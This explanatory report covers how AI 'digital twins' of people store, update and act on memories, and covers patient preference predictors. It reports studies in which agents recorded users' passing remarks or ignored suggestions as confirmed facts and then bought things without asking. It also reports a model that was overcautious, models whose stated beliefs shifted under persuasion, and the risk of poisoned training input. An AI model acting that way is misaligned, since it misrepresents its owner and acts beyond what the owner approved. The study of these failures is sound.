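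Some of these failures would be successes for a twin. Someone who consults a twin to learn what this user thinks about clutter should hear about Sentimental Archiving. More important for twins, the notes often distorted what the user had said. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by recording an opinion as a fact or a stable preference. In 25 percent, it left out that the claim came from the user. If Leo's passing craving becomes "loves steakhouses", nobody reading the note a year later can tell that it rested on one remark. HabitusMem's evidence field would help because it points to the original message.

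Mao and colleagues also tried several corrections with the model MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats all its notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

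Correcting the note therefore works better than taking the claim back in conversation, but asking the agent to make the correction is unreliable. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of requests. An owner who cares about a correction can open the file and check. Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but it would presumably also make the agent rely less on correct notes, which Mao and colleagues didn't measure.

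### Past states treated as current

A note that was accurate when it was written can make a twin act on something that is no longer true. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. A companion plays its own character rather than its user, but it keeps the same kind of record of the user.

Several users described companions that treated old information as current. One companion still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Two days after its user had been in a low mood, it also asked her "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke. Another user wanted an iced drink to cool down, and his companion reminded him not to have anything cold. He also complained that however openly he talked, the companion "still thinks I am very guarded." A user whose companion had stored a temporary mood wished it hadn't,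 but said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

With only eight people, we can't tell how common these problems are. But the examples show that entries need different lifespans. A cold lasts a week or two, a preference for cold drinks may depend on the weather, and a peanut allergy usually lasts for life. It's harder to tell when a description like "guarded" is outdated, because the companion inferred it and there may be no later statement that clearly replaces it. One user wanted to mark entries as outdated herself, and others wanted to inspect, change or delete them.

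Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into a set of instructions that make a model check each memory before using it, starting with whether it is still true. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies to those of models with only brief instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The margins were only 6 and 8 points against similar instructions without the rules on memory, so much of the improvement may come from better general advice on conversation. No human users have judged the replies. The rules can also make a model too cautious. When a user complained about losing sleep over "that thing", one model refused to guess, although its memories included a delayed project and a lease renewal and it could have asked which was the problem.

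### Changes nobody mentions

A written record works well for things people state clearly, such as the son's new curfew or the signing of a document that Karen Watkins's double still listed as unsigned. It can also preserve history that a single set of current preferences would erase. But it can't include a change that left no trace in the data.

Suppose Leo's twin has 100 entries about him, and ten of them become wrong over a year. If he mentions six of the changes and the twin updates those entries correctly, four of the other 94 are wrong, or about 4 percent. If he mentions only two, and the twin updates both correctly, eight of the other 98 are wrong, or about 8 percent. The twin can't identify the wrong entries, because an outdated entry looks the same as a true one unless Leo mentions the change.

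A twin may never record a change, even when Leo mentions it. In the study of agents' notes, Hermes-Agent saved 74 percent of the claims that users presented as notes to remember, but only 23 percent of those they presented as personal opinions. OpenClaw saved 7 percent of the opinions. People often reveal changes in passing, so a twin could easily miss them.

It would help to record when Leo last confirmed an entry as well as when the twin first wrote it. A preference he repeated last week is safer to act on than one he stated three years ago and never mentioned again. His choices can also count as confirmation, but only if he makes them himself. Steakhouse bookings the twin made for him are as misleading as Priya's reading history, which her twin helped shape.

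A record of what Leo wants also doesn't show how he would react to something new, and storing it doesn't change the base model's weights. The twin would have to ask Leo about changes that he never mentions and that don't show in his behaviour.

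## Does retraining or continual updating solve the problem?

A written record leaves the twin's weights unchanged, so a new note affects only the answers for which software retrieves it. Training the twin on new material changes the weights and can affect everything it writes. A builder can periodically rebuild the twin from scratch on the whole record to date, fine-tune the existing twin on each new batch of data, or train it on each exchange soon after it happens.

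### Moving to a new base model

A twin would need to be rebuilt from time to time even if the person never changed, because companies keep replacing base models. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's language model for phones changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

Phones usually personalise a language model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on one person's data. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For one base model with 1.7 billion weights, the adapter has only 17.4 million and takes up 35 megabytes. But an adapter is fitted to the layers of one model, so a new model with different layers can't load it.

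Chen, Ni and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost after model upgrades for 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. The model had to predict which of 15 tags a person gave a film. Starting again with the phone maker's general adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. Copying the old adapter was possible only when the new model had the same structure, and even then accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23 percent of the old model's correct answers changed. Retraining on the person's own tags brought accuracy slightly above its old level, but the phone must keep those tags indefinitely.

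Their system, Heirloom, avoids this by having the old personal model tag the films and training the new one to reproduce its output. Across three upgrades, the new models scored within 1.7 points of models retrained on the real tags. For one upgrade, the whole process took 38 minutes on a phone and used a fifth of its battery.

The new model, however, learns from the old twin rather than from the person, so outdated tastes carry over to the new phone. The experiment couldn't detect this because it didn't test on later tastes. It trained on three quarters of each person's films and tested on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out. If someone upgrades this way every year and never adds new data, each new model will still reflect their old tastes.

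### Forgetting

Repeatedly fine-tuning the same twin carries a different risk. The same weights store old and new material, so training on the new can damage the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A standard measure of it is backward transfer, which Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, define as the average of a(K,j) − a(j,j) over every subject j except the last. Here a(j,j) is the model's score on subject j just after learning it, and a(K,j) is its score on that subject after all K rounds of training. If a twin learns about food, then work, then travel, and by the end its food score has fallen from 80 to 70 and its work score from 75 to 73, backward transfer is −6.

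Paula and colleagues trained three small models on central bank statements, school science and arithmetic in turn. They also tracked each model's predictions on a fixed set of questions kept out of the training. In some cases, the scores on the three tasks looked fine even though the model's behaviour on the other questions had changed harmfully. The study didn't test models of people, but a builder who updates a person's twin on a month of work emails should also check its answers about the person's family.

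A model of a person should forget some things. When Leo gives up meat, his twin should get worse at reproducing what he said in January, even though this would lower its backward transfer score. A fair test would ask Leo the old questions again and score the twin against his current answers.

### Five periods of real writing

The best evidence on repeated updating with real histories comes from *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026). They took abstracts by 100 researchers and Amazon reviews by 100 customers, and divided each person's texts chronologically into five periods. In each period after the first, the model could learn from the earliest 90 percent of the texts and then had to write the rest. The score, ROUGE-1, measures word overlap between the model's text and the real one on a scale from 0 to 1.

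The table shows the scores for abstracts. The third method is a replay method, which mixes selected older texts into each round of training.

| Method | Second period | Fifth period |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| Adapter updated on all new texts | 0.319 | 0.282 |
| Adapter updated with replay (CAMA) | 0.336 | 0.337 |
| Adapter trained on the current period only | 0.321 | 0.318 |
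| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.351 |

Simple repeated fine-tuning ended up performing worse than no personalisation. Training on the current period alone avoided the decline, so in this study training afresh worked better than a long series of updates. On reviews, however, the simple method's score fell only from 0.310 to 0.306 and stayed just above that of the unpersonalised model.

SPRInG updates the adapter on only 30 percent of the new texts, chosen by the sum of two terms. The first measures how much less likely a text is under the current adapter than under the base model, which should pick out new habits. The second measures how likely the text is under the base model alone, which should exclude gibberish. Without the system's other features, training on this selection scored 0.324 on abstracts, compared with 0.300 for training on everything.

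Kim and Kim take this as evidence that the score finds real changes in preference and filters out noise, but their own checks leave this in doubt. Training on a random 30 percent of the texts gave 0.312, so half the gain came from training on less. When they dropped the novelty term and chose texts only by their likelihood under the base model, the result was 0.323, practically the same as with both terms. The two terms tend to favour the same texts, so we can't tell whether the method selects new habits or just well-formed writing.

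Adding stored texts brought a larger improvement. SPRInG keeps up to 50 texts that the updated adapter still predicts badly and gives the model relevant ones as it writes, which raised the score on abstracts from 0.324 to about 0.35. Updating the weights therefore seems to work better alongside stored records than in place of them. However, these results concern wording and subject matter, and a researcher who moves from one disease to another will write very different abstracts without having changed any opinion.

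### Training on every reply

Continual learning can update a model during use, without waiting for a batch. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. The training signal for a word is log(p_after/p_before). If a superfluous word's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in future. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

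A judge preferred the updated model to the original more than 85 percent of the time after 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and more than 95 percent of the time after 200. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences over 1,500 exchanges without losing the earlier ones. Models also mostly kept their general abilities. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, the clearest loss was 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding problems for the smallest model.

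But the users in the personalisation tests were language models with a fixed list of preferences, mostly about style. Real people contradict themselves, and many never complain. The method also teaches an assistant what its user likes to read, whereas a twin has to learn what its person would say. An owner can help by correcting the twin with "I wouldn't put it like that", but an owner who merely enjoys a flattering draft teaches it to flatter.

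### Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes the most ambitious plan for a twin that never stops training. He wants each person to have a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences, and does work on their behalf. It would train on the person's emails, chats and past sessions, then keep training on new text as it arrives, a technique from the 2010s called dynamic evaluation. When it can't tell what its owner wants, it would ask, then train on the answer so it wouldn't have to ask again. It would save everything in an append-only log, which the owner could use to rebuild the twin on a better base model.

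Gwern considers catastrophic forgetting "largely solved" by large models and a little replay. The abstracts experiment is consistent with the claim about replay, since the replay method held steady for four periods while the simple method declined. That experiment used a model with only four billion weights, and larger models should forget less. Gwern would replay public text to preserve general skills such as coding. But replaying the person's own old writing also preserves their old opinions, including any they have dropped.

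Gwern is less confident that training a model on a fact works as well as putting the fact in its context. Models often use a fact better when it is in context, and they can fail to learn negations, such as "Leo no longer eats meat", from training text. His remedy is to have the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about each new item, and to train on those as well.

Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because adjusting the weights takes about twice the work of the prediction itself. Replay might add as little as 5 percent. Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, which he expects to fall. In summer 2026 he was still exploring a first prototype, so there are no results yet. The prototype would use about a gigabyte of his own writing, and few other people have that much.

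A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Guardian Angels* objects that giving a twin someone's values doesn't reliably make the twin that person's ally. Two people who want the same job share a value and are rivals because of it. Keeping the twin up to date wouldn't remove this problem.

### Should the newest answer win?

Every updating method needs a rule for what to do when new evidence contradicts old. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) states its rule explicitly. Its twin is a prompt with sections on a patient's background, behaviour and psychology. Each new version, T(t+1) = U(T(t), Q(t), R(t)), depends on the current version, the latest question and the patient's response. Here U is the rule for revising the twin, not the person's own update rule. If a patient who once denied smoking now mentions an occasional cigarette, the twin uses the recent statement and keeps the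 old one, tagged as possibly out of date.

The researchers tested the system on a health survey in which more than 8,500 people wrote short answers to four questions, including what worried them about seeing a doctor. The twin received three of each person's answers and had to write the fourth. On the question about health knowledge, the three answers raised the similarity between the text GPT-4o wrote as the twin and the person's real answer from 0.292 to 0.337, out of a maximum of 1. On the question about worries, the similarity rose only from 0.554 to 0.556.

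All four answers came from the same survey, so each "update" added missing information about someone who hadn't changed. That is useful for a clinic with incomplete records, but it doesn't show that the loop can track a patient whose trust in doctors is declining. To test that, the researchers would have to survey the same people a year later, give the twin one new answer and see whether its other predictions moved towards the new answers or stayed close to the old ones.

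#### How much weight a new answer deserves

Replacing a person's older answers with their newest one works poorly when answers are noisy. How poorly it works depends on how fast the person changes, and a simple model quantifies this trade-off exactly.

Suppose Maria rates her support for denser housing once a month. Between months, her true opinion takes a random step with variance q. Each answer misses her true opinion by a random error with variance r. When an answer arrives, the twin revises its estimate by a fraction K of the difference:

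new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − old estimate)

If K is 1, the newest answer wins outright. If K is 0, the twin ignores it.

Let P be the variance of the twin's error just before an answer arrives. The best weight is K = P/(P + r), so the twin should learn more from an answer when it is unsure of Maria and less when her answers are noisy. The answer cuts the variance of the error to Pr/(P + r), and the next month's step adds q. In the long run these balance, so P = Pr/(P + r) + q. Rearranging gives P² − qP − qr = 0, and therefore

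P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

If r = 2, an opinion that changes fast (q = 1) has P = (1 + √9)/2 = 2 and K = 2/4 = 0.5. One that changes slowly (q = 0.1) has P = (0.1 + √0.81)/2 = 0.5 and K = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. If the twin's estimate is 4 and Maria answers 8, the estimate should move to 6 for the fast-changing opinion and to 4.8 for the slow-changing one.

The next table gives the long-run variance of the twin's error just after each answer, for three choices of K.

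| | K = 0.2 | K = 0.5 | K = 1 (newest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow opinion (q = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Fast opinion (q = 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A twin that uses the same K for all of Maria's opinions will be wrong about some of them. With K at 0.2, answers at least six months old carry 26 percent of the weight, while at 0.5 they carry less than 2 percent. The twin should therefore use a higher K for opinions that change faster.

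To choose K, a builder has to know q and r. The difference between two answers given m months apart has variance mq + 2r. For the slow opinion, this is 4.1 after one month and 5.2 after twelve. One person rarely gives enough answers to separate q from r. A sensible builder would start with typical values for each kind of question, which panel surveys could supply, and adjust them slowly.

#### Where the model breaks

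The formula assumes that monthly steps are independent and as likely to go up as down, that errors don't carry over from one month to the next, and that q and r stay constant. It also assumes that opinions drift without tending to return to a settled baseline, but most views in the panel surveys fluctuated around one. For those views, K should shrink towards zero as answers accumulate.

The model adapts slowly to sudden conversions. Suppose Maria's slow opinion jumps from 2 to 8 in one month and stays there. With K at 0.2, the gap shrinks by a fifth with each answer, so after eight months the twin is still a full point behind. With K at 0.5, it would be within a point after three. But the slow twin can detect the jump. Its prediction errors should have a variance of P + r = 2.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a miss of six points is nearly four standard deviations. A miss that large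 probably means either a mistake or a conversion, and the twin should give the next few answers much more weight until it is clear which.

Two of the experiments above included an abrupt change. Kleine Buening and colleagues switched their simulated user's tastes from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. Kim and Kim replaced two periods of a person's abstracts with another person's, then switched back. SPRInG's score was never more than 0.007 below its score on the original history. This may show that SPRInG adapts quickly, but it may also mean the score depends only weakly on whose writing the model has learned from.

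### How often to rebuild

A builder who can't update continuously has to choose a rebuilding date. Suppose each rebuild costs c and removes the error due to age. The variance of that error then grows by q a month, so with T months between rebuilds it averages qT/2. If each unit of added variance costs λ a month, the total monthly cost is

c/T + λqT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λq/2, to zero gives the best interval:

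T = √(2c/(λq))

With c = 50, λ = 1 and q = 1, the best interval T is √100, or ten months, and the cost is 5 + 5 = 10 a month. Rebuilding every five months or every twenty would cost 12.5 a month, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough. If q is only 0.1, the best interval is about 32 months.

One rebuild refreshes every trait, so q in the formula has to cover them all, each weighted by the harm its errors do. The best time to rebuild will therefore depend largely on the important traits that change fast. For most twins, computing isn't the main part of c. Rebuilding an interview twin takes another two hours of the person's time, while Heirloom's 38-minute rebuild can run overnight on a charger. If c fell by a factor of 100, the best interval would shrink by a factor of ten.

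The formula also assumes that people drift steadily. If a view only fluctuates around a baseline, the added error eventually levels off, and waiting longer does no further harm. If change comes in jumps, rebuilding after an event such as a divorce or a new job makes more sense than rebuilding on a fixed schedule, such as every ten months.

### Updating can make a twin worse

A twin that takes in new material can change in ways its person hasn't. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked assistants for their views before and after a task. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and by 72.7 percent after persuasion by another model. Reading political texts produced smaller shifts, up to 27.2 percent for Grok 4. Doing research on a subject shifted GPT-5's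 stated beliefs by only 1.7 percent.

The debates used 2025 models without a persona and questions on which models tend to disagree, so a twin built from someone's long-held convictions might be harder to persuade. But a twin that negotiates or answers email is continually exposed to other people's arguments. If those arguments change its position, and it saves the new position as a note or trains on the transcript, the shift becomes part of how it represents its owner.

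A persona can also fade without anyone arguing against it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without any intervention, judges' average rating of the symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54. Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. Instructions aimed at the behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87 percent, but no intervention stopped it.

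The most successful method compared the model's behaviour with its behaviour in the first four turns, which is reasonable for an invented student who isn't supposed to change. The same monitor could make Leo's twin less accurate. If the twin starts out recommending steakhouses, then learns during the conversation that Leo has given up meat and changes its recommendations, the monitor would flag the correction as drift and push the twin back towards steakhouses. Stability is useful only if the profile was right to begin with and still is, so the reference has to come from the person's recent answers.

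#### Text the person didn't write

New data may also come partly from AI. If Leo's twin drafts his emails and he barely reads them before sending, the next update will train the twin on its own words. Suppose a share s of the new material repeats the twin's present estimate. On average, the twin then moves by K(1 − s) of the gap instead of K. With K at 0.2 and three quarters of the text coming from the twin, the effective weight is 0.05. A gap of four points would shrink by 0.2 points in the first month instead of 0.8, yet the twin would seem to predict Leo's emails extremely well. If Leo also comes to think like his drafts, that is a form of lock-in that retraining may not undo.

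Gwern's plan would deliberately add a lot of machine-written commentary. A mistaken interpretation of one remark could then reappear in dozens of paraphrases, each of which the twin might treat as separate evidence. The log should at least mark who wrote each item. Leo's edits to a draft deserve particular attention because they show where he and the twin differ.

### The cost of a constant feed

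A twin needs a steady supply of facts about its person to stay current. Gwern's earlier proposal for a personal wiki would log all the user's actions so that a local model could learn to predict the next one. He mentions emails and Signal chats in his plans for the newer prototype. Those messages also contain the words of friends, relatives and colleagues, who may not have agreed to help train a twin.

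Gwern warns that in the United States, people who give their data to an ordinary cloud company lose legal protection for it. He doubts that most people can run a secure system at home, where thieves and relatives can reach the machine, and prefers encrypted, tamper-proof servers. Even on a perfectly secure server, anyone who can get text into the feed can influence what the twin becomes. Kim and Kim warn of attackers who poison a system with false preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish malicious input from honest input.

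Keeping less personal data reduces its exposure but makes some repairs impossible. SPRInG needs only an adapter of about 6 to 12 megabytes and 50 saved texts per person, and doubling the number of texts didn't improve its results. Heirloom lets a phone discard the person's original choices. But if the adapter has learned something false or private, the reliable way to remove it is to rebuild the adapter from the original records with that information left out, which is possible only if the records were kept. Chen, Ni and colleagues also point out that an adapter can itself reveal information about the data used to train it.

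A constant feed may also be less informative than its size suggests. Gwern himself thinks recording everyday life is less useful than people once believed, because most days are predictable and people rarely do anything that reveals their deeper preferences. A year of Leo's messages might show how he signs off an email but not whether he would still want surgery, which he could answer in a minute if somebody asked him.

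## When should a twin ask, and what if the person cannot answer?

Asking the owner is usually the surest way to update a twin, but a twin that asks about everything saves no work, so it needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption. If the owner can no longer answer, that rule doesn't help, and someone has to decide how much weight to give a twin that nobody can correct.

### When a question is worth the interruption

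Suppose Leo tells his twin in January to buy him a ticket for a music festival when they go on sale. The ticket costs $200 with no refunds, and he would pay $20 to avoid an interruption. Let p be the chance that he has changed his mind, L the loss from acting wrongly and c the cost of asking. The twin should ask if

p × L > c

Here, the twin should ask once p exceeds 20/200, or 10 percent. If people change their minds about such things at a constant rate of 2 percent a month, the chance that Leo has changed his after t months is 1 − e^(−0.02t). This reaches 10 percent at t = −ln(0.9)/0.02, or about 5.3 months. So the twin can buy the ticket in April without asking, but in July it should check with him first. If a mistake would cost $2,000, it should check after about two weeks.

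This calculation includes only the chance that Leo has changed his mind, so it suits wishes he stated himself. If the twin had only inferred that he would like the festival, and such inferences are right 85 percent of the time, the expected loss would be 0.15 × $200 = $30 on the first day, so the twin should ask straight away.

Making an action reversible is sometimes cheaper than asking about it. Suppose the festival also sells a ticket that costs $10 more but that Leo can return for a $25 fee. After a year, the chance that he has changed his mind is about 21 percent, so the expected cost of a mistake is about $43 with the ordinary ticket and $5 with the returnable one. Adding the extra $10 brings the returnable ticket's expected cost to about $15, which is less than the $20 cost of interrupting him.

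### Permission with an end date

The rule applies only if Leo has already given his twin permission to act. He can limit this permission by subject, amount and time, for example by letting it spend up to $200 on festival tickets until the end of June. The spending limit caps the loss from a mistake. A twin that underestimates how quickly Leo changes might go years without asking him, and the end date protects him from this.

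An expired permission can do harm too. If the twin stops paying for Leo's home insurance because its permission ran out, he may be uninsured when his kitchen floods. The twin should ask Leo whether to renew a permission before it expires, and Leo should decide in advance what happens if he doesn't reply. He would probably want the insurance payments to continue.

### Suggestions the owner never accepted

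Current agents are bad at keeping track of what their users have agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 scenarios in which an agent suggests a standing arrangement. In one, the agent offers to accept every invitation when the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees, or ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The agent should accept if the user agreed to the offer, and ask first if the user ignored it.

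A pair of conversations counted as correct only if the agent got both right. The researchers tested four models with several memory systems, and the best combination was correct on 23 percent of pairs. Models that could read the entire conversation were correct on only 3 to 14 percent.

In another scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user, instead of answering, asked when their passport expired. One memory system then recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four models later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking. The study also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When they stored a suggestion the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. A twin that does this will treat its own suggestions as things its owner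 wants.

Models also made mistakes when users agreed to something with conditions. One user accepted video calls "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models also set up a video call with the user's editor. When users had accepted an arrangement and later changed it, models acted correctly 74 percent of the time if they could read the whole conversation, and 40 to 59 percent of the time with the memory systems.

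Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Software checks the ledger before any consequential action. When models could read the entire conversation, the ledger and check raised the share of correct pairs from 6 to 56 percent for DeepSeek and from 13 to 49 percent for Qwen. Larger models than the ones in the study might do better without them. Real conversations are also less clear than these scripts. In a collection of real chats, users ignored 24 percent of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 percent only implicitly, so a twin should get explicit approval before it spends money.

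### Deciding for a patient who cannot answer

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped one morning. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue. In many countries, the relatives' task is to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could.

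Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and a relative or other surrogate tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

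The researchers then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent.

Relatives may not realise how little they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80 percent thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, 35 to 81 percent were right.

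Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would be, and how much they would want their family involved. People could decide in advance which data it may use, for example by excluding social media posts from more than ten years ago.

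Nobody had tested a full P4 by April 2026. That month, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they were still working on a prototype. The closest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It compared models based on demographics, data like those in health records, and richer personal information. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time.

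That is a modest result. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same Swiss survey, 63.3 percent wanted resuscitation, so always predicting yes would be right about that often. The models also weren't language models trained on people's own writing, and the study didn't test whether predictions from old data still hold years later.

Testing a P4 on real patients is harder, because they can't say whether it was right. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions against healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, and also testing them with people close to losing capacity. Some of those people may recover and can then say what they would have wanted, although the illness may have changed their views.

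### Is a predictor better than a search?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 adds nothing useful. If the patient wrote about the relevant treatment, relatives and doctors can read what she wrote. If she didn't, the model will fill the gap with what it learned from other people, in words that may sound like hers.

Her main example is Alice, who needs life support after a car crash and will be paralysed if she survives. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Like DigiDan, a P4 would probably give the view that appears most often in its data. Giving more weight to recent messages wouldn't fix this,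 because Alice was expressing both views at the same time to different people.

Marchegiani proposes a search tool that shows relatives and doctors what the patient actually wrote, with the date, source and context of each statement. The tool would make Alice's doubts visible, but it would also let her family read messages she had hidden from them. Marchegiani suggests having an impartial person bound by confidentiality review the results first.

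Her dilemma leaves out the case where no single message settles the question but many together make one answer more likely. A model might be better than an exhausted relative at combining evidence about Alice's independence, her fear of hospitals and how she cared for her father. The twins built from interviews are some evidence for this, since they had to infer most of the survey answers they got right. But they did much worse on unfamiliar questions, and few people have much experience of choosing whether to stay on life support. If a hospital uses a predictor at all, it should show the supporting messages alongside the prediction.

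Another objection is that a P4 relies on static data about someone who would have gone on changing. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on static memories, and that a P4 could include messages from the past few weeks, when the relatives had not been in touch with the patient. This reply is fair if the patient is in a coma, but if she is awake, relatives can see how she responds now, and a model built from old messages lacks that information.

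Accuracy may also not be enough. According to Marchegiani, the bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires following preferences they expressed through an act of self-determination. An attitude that a model finds in old emails wasn't expressed through such an act.

### How stable are wishes about treatment?

Two large studies seem to disagree about how much these wishes change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 Dutch people with advance directives, documents that record their wishes in case they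 lose capacity. Among those who had experienced an event such as illness or bereavement, about 97 to 98 percent said each time that their views had stayed the same or become stronger.

The studies measured different things. The review compared what patients said at different times and counted anyone who changed even once. If a patient gives an uncharacteristic answer to a yes-or-no question 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one inconsistency is 18 percent with two interviews but 41 percent with five (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.41), even if the patient's settled wishes never change. Among the better studies in the review, the share of patients who changed rose by 7 percentage points with each additional interview but did not vary with the length of the study. This looks more like fluctuation than steady drift.

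The Dutch study may make wishes look too stable, because it relied on people's own reports of whether their views had changed instead of comparing their answers over time. The participants were also members of organisations that supply advance directives, so most had probably thought about the subject more than other people. Even so, 6 to 10 percent of the larger group revised their directive or wrote a new one in each 18-month period.

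Fluctuating answers matter more in a hospital than in a survey, because doctors may have to act on a single answer. Murali and colleagues found that changes in patients' wishes were linked to their health, their emotions and how well they understood their prognosis. A twin built from one conversation, on a day when the patient felt hopeless, could preserve a wish the patient would have dropped days later. Several conversations, with a record of how the patient felt and what they understood each time, would be a better basis.

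The risk that a person will lose capacity is also a reason to ask sooner. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Leo's recorded wish about life support is out of date, and a 5 percent chance that he will lose capacity before the next check. If the wrong treatment would be as bad as losing $10,000, waiting has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.05 × 10,000 = $50, which is more than the $20 cost of interrupting him.

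The twin could help most at this stage by drafting an advance directive for Leo to correct and sign. Earp and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Ballantyne and Style, and Marchegiani reports that the bioethicist Davide Battisti also wants AI to help patients write directives rather than guess their wishes later. A signed draft would meet Annoni's objection, as long as Leo read it carefully.

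### Margo's two sets of wishes

Even a clear record leaves a problem if the patient is awake and seems to want something else. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no obvious order. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In his book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she now needed that treatment.

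Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He had already argued in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that we can consider someone with dementia either as the person they are now or in light of their whole life, including its final stage of dementia. He thought the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo could do this when she signed the directive but can't now, so her present wishes don't cancel it.

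He gives a similar answer about what is good for her. People have experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, and critical interests in living the kind of life they think is worthwhile. Margo thought that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole. Dworkin thinks this critical interest still counts after she has forgotten it, and outweighs her enjoyment. His argument works only if Margo is still the person who signed, and he believes that personal identity survives dementia.

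Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, gives more weight to the patient as they are now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten their death. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that the shortcomings of deciding in advance and our duties to protect people with disabilities are both reasons to limit the power of directives over dementia care.

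If Margo signed because she expected to be miserable, her directive rests on a mistake, and following it might not serve even her earlier values. Dworkin's case is much stronger if she wrote that she wanted no treatment even if she was happy. Then the two sides really disagree about whether an interest she no longer remembers can outweigh one she feels every day.

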